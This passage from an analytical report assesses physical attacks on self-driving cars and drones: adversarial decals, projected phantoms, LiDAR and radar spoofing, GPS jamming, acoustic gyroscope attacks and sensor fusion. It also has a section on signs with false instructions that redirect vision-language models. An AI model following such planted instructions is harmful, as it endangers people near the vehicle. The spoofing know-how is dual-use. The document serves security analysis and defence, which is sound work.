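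These results suggest that RAND's limit of about 100 feet doesn't apply generally, at least when the designer has a copy of the detector. The camera and the size of the print matter as well as the height. But a detector's average confidence can drop without it missing a car, and Woo and Lee tested only one, fairly old detector. Their table of outdoor results also cites earlier work, so those results may not come from a new test.

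In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a decal's success depended heavily on height. With the camera almost directly overhead, it worked 69% of the time at 19–30 metres, 18% at 30–40 metres, 7% at 40–50 metres and 4% at 50–63 metres. An opponent's chance of success is therefore an average over the heights $h$ at which the drone flies:

$$p = \sum_h w_h\,p_h$$

Here $w_h$ is the share of time the drone spends at each height and $p_h$ is the decal's success rate there. The decal would succeed 24% of the time against a drone that spent equal time in the four bands, and about 5% of the time against one that stayed above 40 metres. Flying higher could therefore make each success almost five times as expensive for the opponent without any software changes, but the drone's camera would also record everything else in less detail.

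Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to imitate flight. All 21 tests within the simulated range of heights failed. If a decal worked with probability $p$, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{21}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 13.3%. The success rate predicted by their simulation was about 12%, so 21 tests were too few to show whether the decals lose their effect outside simulation.

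### Computed patterns and ordinary concealment

Some attacks that look sophisticated may work mostly because they cover part of the target. RAND's report argues that opponents often have cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide things than computed patterns. Hartnett and colleagues note that a vandal could cover a stop sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. That would probably fool some human drivers too, whereas a computed sticker could leave the sign readable to people. This might justify the sticker's extra cost for someone who wants to fool only machines, but a truck crew hiding from a drone doesn't need to stay recognizable to people.

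A fair test therefore compares a computed pattern with an ordinary object or disturbance as well as with no interference. In this table, a lower percentage is better for the opponent.

| Source | What the test measured | No interference | Ordinary interference | Computed interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | Aerial detector's accuracy on edited images, first layout | 56% | 20% (random print) | 6% |
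| Woo and Lee | The same, second layout | 56% | 40% (random print) | 11% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Simulated vehicles still detected, one of four detectors | 100% | 95.1% (ordinary decal) | 94.7% |
| RAND's Zhang and colleagues | Speakers correctly identified from recordings | 82% | 32% (lower-quality audio) | 70% |

A random print accounts for 72% of the lost accuracy in Woo and Lee's first layout and 37% in the second, so computing the pattern added a good deal, but less than a comparison with bare cars suggests. Their outdoor measure compares patterned cars with bare ones, so it can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of having any print. The detector from Shrestha and colleagues is their most extreme case. Across all four, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from the presence of a decal, whatever was printed on it.

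Ordinary methods outperformed computed attacks most clearly in the speaker test, but the comparison was uneven because RAND's researchers used an attack designed for speech-to-text software against software that identifies voices. Their Jeep experiment compared printed patterns with no patterns and did not test a camouflage net or a tarpaulin. Their preference for ordinary concealment against cameras is plausible, but it rests more on judgement than on a direct comparison.

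Ordinary methods can also lose their effect quickly. In another RAND simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar-image detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The reflectors might even have helped the detector's owner, because bright spots on a radar image tend to attract attention.

RAND's researchers also argue that a pattern with a 99% success rate couldn't hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, a 1% chance of detection per frame gives one detection every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough for clever software to build a track. Their calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. That is doubtful because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so the detections might come in short bursts with long gaps between them.

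The software must also tell real detections from false alarms, and one way is to require several detections in a row. Even if errors in different frames were unrelated, a tracker that needed three consecutive detections would take more than nine hours on average to confirm a vehicle with a 1% chance of detection per frame. A pattern that worked 99% of the time could therefore defeat such a tracker, but none of the outdoor tests of aerial patterns described above came close to that rate. Against a pattern that worked 70% of the time, the same tracker would need less than two seconds on average.

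Results since 2022 mostly support RAND's doubts about hiding vehicles from high-flying cameras, but they support those doubts less strongly for low-flying drones. RAND's report left decoys and other ways of causing false detections for later work. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) expresses the same general doubt about academic attacks and adds that an opponent with access to the owner's computers would often find hacking more practical, but a truck crew under a drone has no such access.

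### Signs that mislead models that read

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Researchers have begun using such models to help drones and cars in rare situations, where ordinary training data is scarce. A model that can read a road-closure notice can also read a misleading one, so an opponent may be able to influence it with printed words. The sign doesn't have to be unlike the model's training data, which includes plenty of text, and people can read it too.

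Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs bearing false instructions on several systems. The highest success rates were 95.5% against a system for tracking objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving model, 72.8% against a simulated drone choosing where to land, and at least 87% against a real robotic vehicle. The signs worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish.

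The attacker in these tests could query the model but couldn't see its internal numbers, a much easier condition to meet than RAND's full-knowledge case. The attacker did know the system's task and its standing instructions. Signs with plausible wording didn't always work. In two examples, a driving model correctly stopped for crossing pedestrians despite signs urging it to continue, though one of those signs worked after its colours were changed. Whoever designs a sign therefore still has to search for one that works, but can then reuse it, because the signs also worked in new scenes and on average transferred to other models more than 70% of the time.

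*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the weakness as systemic, arising from how these models learn to connect images with language. If so, blocking one phrase or typeface won't remove it.

Ignoring all text isn't a safe defence against misleading signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited street scenes, with an instruction to drive ahead. The model turned right because of the words on an advertising billboard, but in another scene it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. The researchers' defence, which judges whether a sign is relevant before the vehicle acts, handled both scenes correctly. These are illustrations, not road tests, but they show why the owner has to work out which signs the vehicle should obey, including ones it has never seen, which is harder than detecting writing.

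A misleading sign can steer a vehicle only if the language model has enough influence over the vehicle's movements. In Waymo's design, other components also shape the car's path, so a sign could mislead the Gemini-based component without changing the path.

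## Blinding and spoofing the sensors themselves

An opponent can also send light, radio waves or sound into a sensor to corrupt its measurements before any trained model processes them. A misleading road sign, by contrast, leaves the camera working normally. The equipment for attacking a sensor usually costs more than a printed image and has to be running while the vehicle passes, but the opponent can switch it off afterwards and leave nothing on the road.

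How well a sensor can resist spoofing depends largely on who produces the signal it measures. LiDAR and radar transmit their own signals, so their makers can design them to mark those signals and reject anything that lacks the mark. A camera records whatever light arrives, and a satellite-navigation receiver relies on transmitters more than 20,000 kilometres away that its owner doesn't control.

### Cameras

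Very strong light saturates part of a camera's image, and automatic exposure takes time to adjust after a sudden change in brightness. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test in which bursts of light from 0.5 metres away blinded a widely used camera for up to six seconds. The method worked only at distances between 0.5 and 2 metres, a range that a car travelling at 60 km/h crosses in about a tenth of a second.

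*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) concludes that LEDs can blind a camera only in the dark and from a few metres, because the power needed grows exponentially with distance. That overstates the growth for a plain lamp, where the power needed rises with the square of the distance, but ten times the range still takes a hundred times the power.

A laser beam stays narrow and reaches farther, but the opponent has to keep it on a small lens that may be moving. Sources disagree on how long the camera stays blind. *Towards robust sensing* reports complete blindness for about three seconds, whereas *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) says that a driver-assistance camera never recovered from a short burst. The cameras or the exposures may have differed. Even three seconds is serious, because a car at 60 km/h travels 50 metres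 in that time. A robotaxi with 13 cameras is less vulnerable than a car with one, because a beam aimed at one lens leaves the others working.

Projected images are closer to decoys. The security researcher Yisroel Mirsky describes experiments in which a pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla on Autopilot brake. A road sign that flashed up briefly in a billboard advertisement made the car stop in the middle of the road. According to the newsletter article *Phantom Menace*, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance cameras, responded that its system had seen an image of a street sign, "and this is good enough", and Tesla declined to comment on a car whose internal settings the researchers had changed.

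Mirsky and colleagues' defence against these projections needs no new hardware. Several small models each assess a different aspect of the detected object, and the software combines their outputs to decide whether it is real. Mirsky reports that the defence caught 99.4% of projections with no false alarms. *Phantom Menace* reports 97.6%, with 2% of real objects mislabelled. The second result would be much worse for a car, because a false alarm here means ignoring a real object, and few owners would accept a defence that ignored one real pedestrian in 50.

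Some cameras also record near-infrared light, which people can't see, so an opponent can change what the camera records without alerting anyone nearby. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports indoor tests with the light source two metres from a road sign, mostly using a camera without an infrared filter. One set of tests was run at 1,000 lux, and full daylight is at least ten times brighter. A filter is cheap and defeats such attacks, but *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) warns that it may harm vision in low light, and carmakers may want infrared sensitivity for detecting lane markings.

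### LiDAR and the sensors that broke the early attacks

A basic LiDAR treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo. Because it measures distance by timing echoes, an error of 100 billionths of a second moves a point by 15 metres. An opponent can create a phantom car by adding enough false points in the shape of one, or hide a real car by displacing its points. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, explain that when no signal returns, the system treats the space as empty.

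*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, described the first public demonstration in 2015. The Los Angeles Times' *Lasers pose risk to self-driving cars, researcher finds* (2015) put the cost of the parts at about $60. Popular Science's *Hackers Can Trick LiDAR Used in Autonomous Cars With Laser Pointer* reported a range of about 300 feet, or 90 metres. A decade later, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, listed the range of the same experiment as one metre. The one-metre figure is safer to use because it comes from people who have built such equipment. The device sent the LiDAR's own light back to it after a delay, so the phantom objects could never appear closer than the device.

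Later teams removed that restriction by predicting when the LiDAR would fire. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) report that attacks went from injecting about 10 false points in 2017 to about 200 in 2020. Their own attack injected more than 6,000, enough to draw a recognisable car or person. But nearly all the earlier work had used a single model of LiDAR, introduced in 2016, which fires in a fixed sequence. Of the nine models the team tested, it was the only one on which an attacker could place a chosen shape.

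Newer LiDARs defeated the attack largely as a side effect of features meant to keep nearby units from picking up one another's pulses. Some varied the timing of each pulse at random. Others sent pairs of pulses separated by a particular gap, called a fingerprint, and discarded echoes without it. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists three LiDARs from 2016 and 2017 with neither feature. Of the six models it lists from 2019 to 2021, five randomise their timing and the sixth uses fingerprints.

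Random pulse timing scatters the false points, so the phantom loses its shape. In Sato and colleagues' simulations, phantom cars fooled five detectors 80–100% of the time with the old sensor's fixed timing. With the timing of five newer sensors, the average success rate fell to 16–34%, depending on the detector. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which studies false points meant to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, also calls randomised pulses an effective defence.

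The training data mattered just as much. With randomised timing, one detector design still mistook every phantom for a real object when trained on one public dataset, but a version from Baidu's Apollo driving software did so for only 10% of them. The version trained on the public dataset could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points, so it was hard to hide a real car from it but easy to invent a false one. The Apollo version was harder to fool with a false car but easier to hide a real one from. An owner can adjust this trade-off by retraining the detector, but making it more resistant to phantoms may also make it easier to erase a pedestrian.

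### Hiding objects from the newer LiDARs

An opponent who only wants to hide something doesn't need to place points accurately. Flooding the sensor with pulses scatters the real points at random, and randomised timing doesn't prevent this, because some false pulse arrives whenever the LiDAR is detecting returns. Sato and colleagues used flooding to make five real cars undetectable to Apollo's model for more than ten seconds. In a driving simulator, a car approaching a stopped sedan at 40 km/h hit it in every trial where flooding began at 18 metres or farther. This happened both with old sensors and with one that randomised its timing.

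The fingerprinted LiDAR did much better. Flooding still hid objects from one detector 32% of the time, but the simulated car never crashed, including in 30 trials at the distances where every other car had crashed. This was probably because tracking bridged the gaps in detection. If the true crash rate were 10%, 30 trials would pass without a crash only about 4% of the time.

That result held for about a year. In a February 2025 security conference paper, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked moving vehicles from 110 metres away. Their equipment tracked the target, and they used a modified flood against a fingerprinted sensor. Earlier tests on moving targets had gone no faster than 5 km/h. The table shows how often the detector missed a pedestrian as the car approached at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are miss rates calculated from the paper's detection rates.

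| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised LiDAR, no attack | Randomised LiDAR, attacked | Fingerprinted LiDAR, no attack | Fingerprinted LiDAR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

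The attack clearly worked against the randomised LiDAR at distances down to 20 metres, which is what a car needs to brake from 60 km/h. The results for the fingerprinted LiDAR are harder to interpret. The attack hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres, but at 20–30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. Within ten metres the detector did better under attack, which suggests that the close-range figures are noisy.

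The distance at which an attack fades affects how long the car has to react. A car that first detects a pedestrian at 40 metres can travel another 20 metres before it must brake, which gives its computer 1.2 seconds to react. At 30 metres it has 0.6 seconds. Fingerprinting may therefore still have prevented some crashes, but the evidence is weak because the detector misses half of all pedestrians at that range even without an attack.

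The team also attacked a small vehicle running open-source driving software. It drove into an inflatable car at 5 km/h, and in another test, while travelling at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there. The vehicle had an older LiDAR, and the tests took place at night on a private road. The method assumes a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. The researchers call their system "costly" without giving a price, and they acknowledge that robotaxi companies such as Waymo may have their own protections. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues write that it is still difficult to place a phantom within five metres of a car with modern sensors.

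So the early $60 is a misleading price for attacking a car today. To defeat randomised timing or fingerprints, an attacker has to build a device that can find a small sensor at a distance and stay aimed at it. Defeating fingerprints also requires some knowledge of the sensor's scan. In the cost ratio, the newer sensors raised $c$ and lowered $p$, although their makers had added these features for another reason.

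### What a stronger LiDAR costs

A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but each measurement would need more pulses, and eye-safety rules cap the total laser power. Splitting the same power among $N$ pulses leaves each with $1/N$ of it, so by Sato and colleagues' estimate

$$\text{range} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A LiDAR that reaches 200 metres with one pulse per measurement would reach 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. Its range would be shorter on every trip, even without an attack. Randomised timing does not reduce range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs as highly cost-effective.

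Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, get more security from two pulses by varying their relative strength as well as the gap between them. The LiDAR accepts a pair only if both match what it has just sent:

$$|\Delta\hat{t}-\Delta t|\le\tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r}-r|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time gap sent, $r$ is the ratio of strengths, the hats mark measured values, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. As an invented example, suppose a false pair has a 10% chance of passing each test. Among 20 false pairs, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes the timing test. If the two tests are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes both.

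In a trial with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the two tests kept 73% of the points under a flooding attack that otherwise destroyed them all. The chip's receiver circuits also used 57% less power per channel than the lowest-power earlier design in the comparison, so the extra security needn't increase the sensor's power use. The result is still early, because the team worked indoors, applied the strength test afterwards to recorded data, and didn't try the modified flooding attack that had beaten ordinary fingerprints.

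Another type of LiDAR emits a continuous beam and compares the returning light with a copy of that beam, which makes light from other sources much easier to reject. Nonaka and colleagues say that cost and complexity limit its use in cars.

Software can recover some of the objects that jamming hides from a LiDAR. The sensor normally keeps only the strongest peak in each returning signal and discards the rest, including weaker echoes from real objects. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole signal instead. Jamming pulses reach neighbouring receivers in the sensor at the same moment and look the same in each, whereas real echoes differ with the object each beam hits. A model trained to remove the common pattern recovered 92% of hidden vehicles in static tests and 73% in driving tests.

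The team trained the model entirely on simulated attacks and ran it with a production-ready LiDAR, so it is closer to use than the chip. But in a typical scan from the paper, the software has to process 800 time steps for each of 57,600 directions, where an ordinary LiDAR passes on a single point per direction. Owners of existing sensors can install the software only if the manufacturer gives them access to the raw signal.

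Neither kind of fingerprint helps against a mirror, which can redirect the LiDAR's own correctly marked pulses so that an object seems to be somewhere else. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes its defence as the first to remove such phantom points using software alone. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated a LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference instead of light.

### Radar

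A car's radar transmits a radio tone that sweeps in frequency, and mixes each echo with the tone it is sending at that moment. The difference in frequency gives the distance, and changes from one sweep to the next give the speed. An attacker can hide the echoes with noise in the same band, or create a false object with a signal that follows the same sweep.

In 2016 Chen Yan, Wenyuan Xu and Jianhao Liu jammed the radar of a parked Tesla so that an object in front of it vanished from the car's display. Their laboratory equipment cost about $90,000, 1,500 times as much as the parts in the first LiDAR demonstration. It was general-purpose test gear, and a dedicated device could be much cheaper. A car driving on a road would also be harder to disrupt than a parked one. It is unclear how much harder, because Khan and colleagues found limited real-world testing across the 48 studies of perception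 attacks they reviewed.

A radar can vary its sweeps unpredictably so that a prepared false signal no longer matches. On radars whose chips allow it, this mostly requires a software change and reduces range only slightly. It works only if the radar changes faster than the opponent can follow. In 2024 engineers at Duke University showed a system that worked out an unfamiliar car radar's settings in under a quarter of a second and could then add or hide objects. That is fast enough to fool a radar that keeps the same settings for a whole journey, but changing them with every sweep would leave almost no time to respond. Varying the sweep does little against plain noise, though the owner can at least tell from the noise that something is wrong.

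### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals reach the ground with a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so a weak transmitter nearby can drown them out. An opponent can also imitate the civilian signals, because their format is public. Pocket jammers have sold online for less than $100, although using one is illegal in most countries. In 2012 a truck driver in New Jersey used a jammer to hide his movements from his employer and disrupted a landing system being tested at Newark airport.

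GPS interference is already routine, unlike LiDAR spoofing. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. IATA, the airlines' trade body, recorded 220% more losses of GPS signal in 2024 than in 2021. Most of the affected airliners were flying near wars, where the combatants were probably trying to stop drones and missiles. A single transmitter affects every receiver in range, so the cost per receiver can be very small even when the transmitter is expensive.

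Spoofing takes more skill than jamming but can steer a vehicle. In 2013 a team led by the engineer Todd Humphreys took a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean. The crew corrected a small drift shown on their instruments, which put the yacht on the wrong heading without setting off an alarm. The team had its equipment on board with the crew's permission, which made the attack considerably easier than it would be from another ship. Self-driving cars usually combine satellite positions with other measurements, but *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) notes that the security of such combined systems is a major concern.

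Galileo, Europe's satellite-navigation system, began offering authenticated messages to the public in July 2025 through a service called OSNMA. Each satellite sends a short code with its navigation data and releases the key to that code later. The receiver then uses the key to check that the code matches the data. Forged data fails this check because a forger would need the key before its release. The service is free, and a compatible receiver may need only new software. Europe paid the development cost $G$ once, and that cost is spread over every receiver that uses the service.

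OSNMA authenticates a message's contents but not its arrival time, so an opponent who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it with a delay may still shift the computed position. It also doesn't stop jamming, which requires no forged messages.

An owner can counter jamming by fitting an antenna made of several elements. Combining their outputs makes the receiver almost insensitive to signals from a jammer's direction while it still receives the satellites. An antenna with $n$ elements can block at most $n-1$ directions, so the opponent can counter a four-element antenna by placing a fourth jammer in a different location. The advantage then depends on whether adding an element to every drone costs more than adding a jammer on the ground. Such antennas can cost thousands of dollars. That is a modest share of the price of a $35,000 Shahed, to which Russia has fitted them, but more than the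 full price of many small attack drones.

A drone can also navigate by camera, comparing the ground below with stored images. Radio jamming doesn't affect this method, which is one reason drone makers have put more image processing on board. A drone that already has a camera needs mainly software and a better processor to do this. But open water has no features to match, and darkness, cloud or fresh snow can make familiar ground unrecognisable. The camera is also vulnerable to all the interference described above.

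### Motion sensors

Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure a machine's own movement without any outside signal, so they are well suited to checking the other sensors. *D-SLAMSpoof* reports that comparing LiDAR positions with motion data suppressed the sudden errors caused by spoofing, though the best settings were hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

They can't replace satellite navigation for long, because small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount $b$, the error in position after time $t$ is

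$$\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$$

An accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift less but cost far more. A vehicle may therefore pass through a few hundred metres of jammed road unharmed, but it can't rely on these sensors until the jamming ends if the jammer covers a whole region.

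Cheap motion sensors contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch can make it vibrate as though the machine were moving. In 2015 Yunmok Son and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested 15 gyroscopes and found that seven responded this way. They also exposed two drones to the sound, and one lost control and crashed. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that drones are more vulnerable than cars because they rely on motion sensors to stay stable from moment to moment, while a car stays upright if a gyroscope fails.

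The speaker in that test was mounted on the drone itself. The team calculated that a far louder source might work from about 40 metres, which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds. Defences against this attack are among the cheapest for any sensor. Foam around the circuit board absorbs much of the sound, though it adds a little weight and traps some heat. A designer can also choose a gyroscope that doesn't respond at pitches a speaker can easily produce.

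## From one fooled sensor to a failure of the whole vehicle

Most experiments on patterns and false signals end with a wrong label or measurement. Such an error can be many steps away from harming anyone, and every later stage that undoes it raises the opponent's cost per success.

### Road-sign attacks on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a team in California, measured part of this gap for road signs in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested three published methods of hiding signs from a detector, dating from 2018, 2019 and 2022, on four commercially available cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The paper lists five models, including one the team didn't test, so that readers can't match results to manufacturers.

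Each car uses a camera to read signs and display them to the driver. Two of the four cars read stop signs and three read speed limits, so one car does both. The team couldn't see inside the cars' software, so it computed its patterns against two public detectors, a method called a transfer attack. Three methods, two detectors and five sign-reading functions make 30 combinations, and the team tested each in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The cars read every unaltered sign correctly.

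In 28 of the 30 combinations, the pattern never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the three original papers. The other two combinations worked in all three runs, and both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. One of them used the 2018 method, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three, at 18.9%. The 2022 method failed on all four cars in this test, although it had the highest published rate, at 89.8%, and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car.

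The chance that an attempt will work therefore depends on the combination of pattern and car, so the 6.67% figure doesn't apply to every attempt. Repeating an attempt with the wrong combination presumably wouldn't help, but an opponent who knew the right one might succeed nearly every time. Finding it takes some development work, though not a huge amount, since the team needed a little over two hours to test all its signs on one car. On a public road, the success rate would then depend mainly on what share of the passing cars were the vulnerable model.

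Three runs per combination are too few to show that a pattern works reliably, since one that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in 20. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. The team also judged success by the dashboard display and did not test whether a car would drive through a junction. In an ordinary car, a driver who is paying attention would still see the sign.

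### Why a sign is harder to hide than to invent

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars resisted the attacks partly because they keep signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking retains an object for at most about three seconds after losing it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took.

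This design is sensible for driving, since a lorry may block the view of a stop sign that still applies. It also makes the two kinds of attack very unequal. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign, because a single clear view is enough to put it in memory. An appearing attack has to work only once. If the car has $m$ separate chances to register a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

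$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

With 20 such moments, a pattern that works 90% of the time at each one hides the sign on only 12% of approaches. To hide it on 90% of approaches, the pattern would have to work 99.5% of the time at each moment. But a pattern that works 10% of the time at each moment is enough to make a false sign appear on 88% of approaches.

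Success also varies with distance and angle as the car approaches the sign. Wang and colleagues therefore measured each method's success at several distances and multiplied the results, allowing for the car's speed and the time it needs to register a sign. In these tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

| Hiding method | Average success per frame | Success at its worst distance | Estimated success over the whole approach |
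|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The 2018 method hid the sign almost perfectly from far away, but one weak stretch nearer the car undid most of that. An average over all distances, the usual measure in this research, conceals such a weakness. (The estimate for the 2022 method is slightly above its worst figure because some of the cars in the calculation take up to a second to register a sign and can miss a brief view of it.)

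The 2019 paper included both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the hiding pattern fooled it in about three times as many frames as the appearing pattern. But when the calculation includes memory, the appearing attack succeeds on 88% of approaches and the hiding attack on 45%. Against detectors that the patterns were not made for, the appearing attack succeeds on 64% and the hiding attack on 12%.

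Memory can also make refinements to an attack almost useless. The 2019 paper included a design meant to make a false sign detectable over a longer range. It raised success per frame by 22 percentage points, but success over the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%. An opponent who wants a false sign therefore has little reason to use the better design.

#### Moments that depend on one another

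Successive moments in a real approach are not independent, just as neighbouring frames of a drone's video are not, so a pattern that fails at one moment will probably fail at the next. In the road tests, each of the 30 combinations worked in all three of its runs or in none. If the moments in each approach had been independent, some combinations should have worked in only one or two runs. The result seems to have depended on the match between pattern and car, which was fixed before the car moved.

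Dependence between moments narrows the gap between hiding a real sign and making a false one appear. At the extreme, a pattern either works for the whole approach or fails for all of it. A 90% success rate per moment then hides the sign on 90% of approaches, and a 10% rate produces a false sign on only 10%. In the 20-moment example, the figure for hiding therefore lies between 12% and 90%, and the figure for appearing between 10% and 88%. These ranges are too wide for forecasting, but an opponent whose patterns have the same success rate per moment for both purposes should never find hiding easier.

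The number of moments also depends on speed. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. The cars on the roof had about six times as long to get one good look at the sign, so the 6.67% may be too low for traffic at normal speed.

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance, either. The one car without sign memory withstood every pattern, and the car that the patterns fooled had it. Four cars are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that the patterns often failed simply because they didn't suit the cars' detectors. Wang and colleagues present memory as one possible major factor, and their data support little more than that.

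### From a wrong detection to a crash

After a stop sign goes missing from a display, several more things must go wrong before a collision. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues traced how errors pass through the later stages of a self-driving system and found that the errors from many published attacks would probably disappear before they affected how the vehicle drives.

One difficulty for an attacker is that an error generally has to last for many frames before the planner acts on it, because tracking smooths over brief faults. In one experiment that the survey covers, sustaining a false prediction of another car's movement for six frames was substantially harder than producing it in one. The finding that a false sign has to appear only once therefore doesn't extend to obstacles. A car has good reason to remember a sign after a short look, though even that look may last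 a second, or some 20 frames. But a phantom car that flickers on and off looks like the noise that trackers are built to discard.

The error also has to be close to the vehicle. A phantom far down the road gives the planner time to slow gently and may be gone by the time the car gets there. The car brakes hard only for something directly ahead. But nearby objects are the hardest to fake or erase, because they fill more of the camera's picture and return more laser points. Many attacks therefore work best farther away, where they do the least harm. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that removed an object from a LiDAR's view at distances down to five metres, though it grew less effective as the object came nearer.

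Some errors also cause harm only in certain situations. Missing a stop sign leads to a crash only if other traffic is crossing, and perhaps not even then if the car's map includes the sign. A delayed detection matters only at certain relative speeds. An opponent must arrange such a situation or wait for one, and papers rarely include the cost of waiting.

Researchers often test attacks on a simplified system that connects a public detector, tracker and prediction model. Real driving software contains more rules and exceptions. Baidu's Apollo, for example, uses a neural network to predict another car's path only when that car is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it bases the prediction mostly on the lane. In a published attack on a different system, objects placed around a parked car made the software predict that the car would move off. Zhang and colleagues point out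 that Apollo doesn't predict paths for stationary cars, so it wouldn't make this error.

Later stages such as tracking and prediction can enlarge a small error as well as correct it, and a mistake about the vehicle's own position spreads to everything that depends on that position, including where the software places other cars. The survey concludes that attacks that exploit these effects require precise and lasting control, which few sensor attacks have achieved outdoors. These are expert judgements about how systems behave, not measurements. Fifteen specialists checked them and mostly approved, but each reviewed a paper that he or she had written or knew well.

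### Sensor fusion as a defence and as a target

The most common defense against an attack on one sensor is to add a second kind of sensor. How much this helps depends on how the car combines their readings. Suppose an opponent can fool a camera 30% of the time and a LiDAR 30% of the time, independently (both figures are invented). If the car reacts to anything either sensor detects, the opponent must fool both to hide an object, which works 9% of the time, but needs to fool only one to make a false object appear, which works 51% of the time. If the car reacts only when both sensors agree, hiding an object works 51% of the time and creating a false one works 9% of the time.

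No fixed rule for combining sensor readings makes it hard both to trigger a needless stop and to hide a person from the vehicle. A careful designer will usually choose the rule that risks a needless stop, because that is less bad than running someone over. Modern fusion software learns how far to trust each sensor instead of following a fixed rule, but the same trade-off applies.

Zhang and colleagues treat fusion as a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. Their survey covers 59 attacks on detection or positioning, but researchers had evaluated only four of them under sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 apply to vehicles that rely on one sensor for the task, as some cars do but a Waymo does not.

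Khan and colleagues have similarly little evidence but are more worried, because they consider fusion itself a target. The vehicle also depends on the software that reconciles conflicting sensor readings, and an opponent who understands that software can exploit the redundancy to attack the vehicle. Only six of the 48 studies they reviewed interfered with the fusion stage. Sixteen proposed a defence based on several sensors, often without evidence that it would stop the attack being studied.

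The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because an attack designed for one sensor will often fail against two, while one designed for both may still work. Published work includes single physical objects that mislead a camera and a LiDAR together, so the opponent doesn't always have to buy a second device. But the designer has less freedom when an object must fool both sensors, and has to know or guess how the car combines them. Fusion probably raises the opponent's development cost more than the cost of each later use, though nobody has measured by how much.

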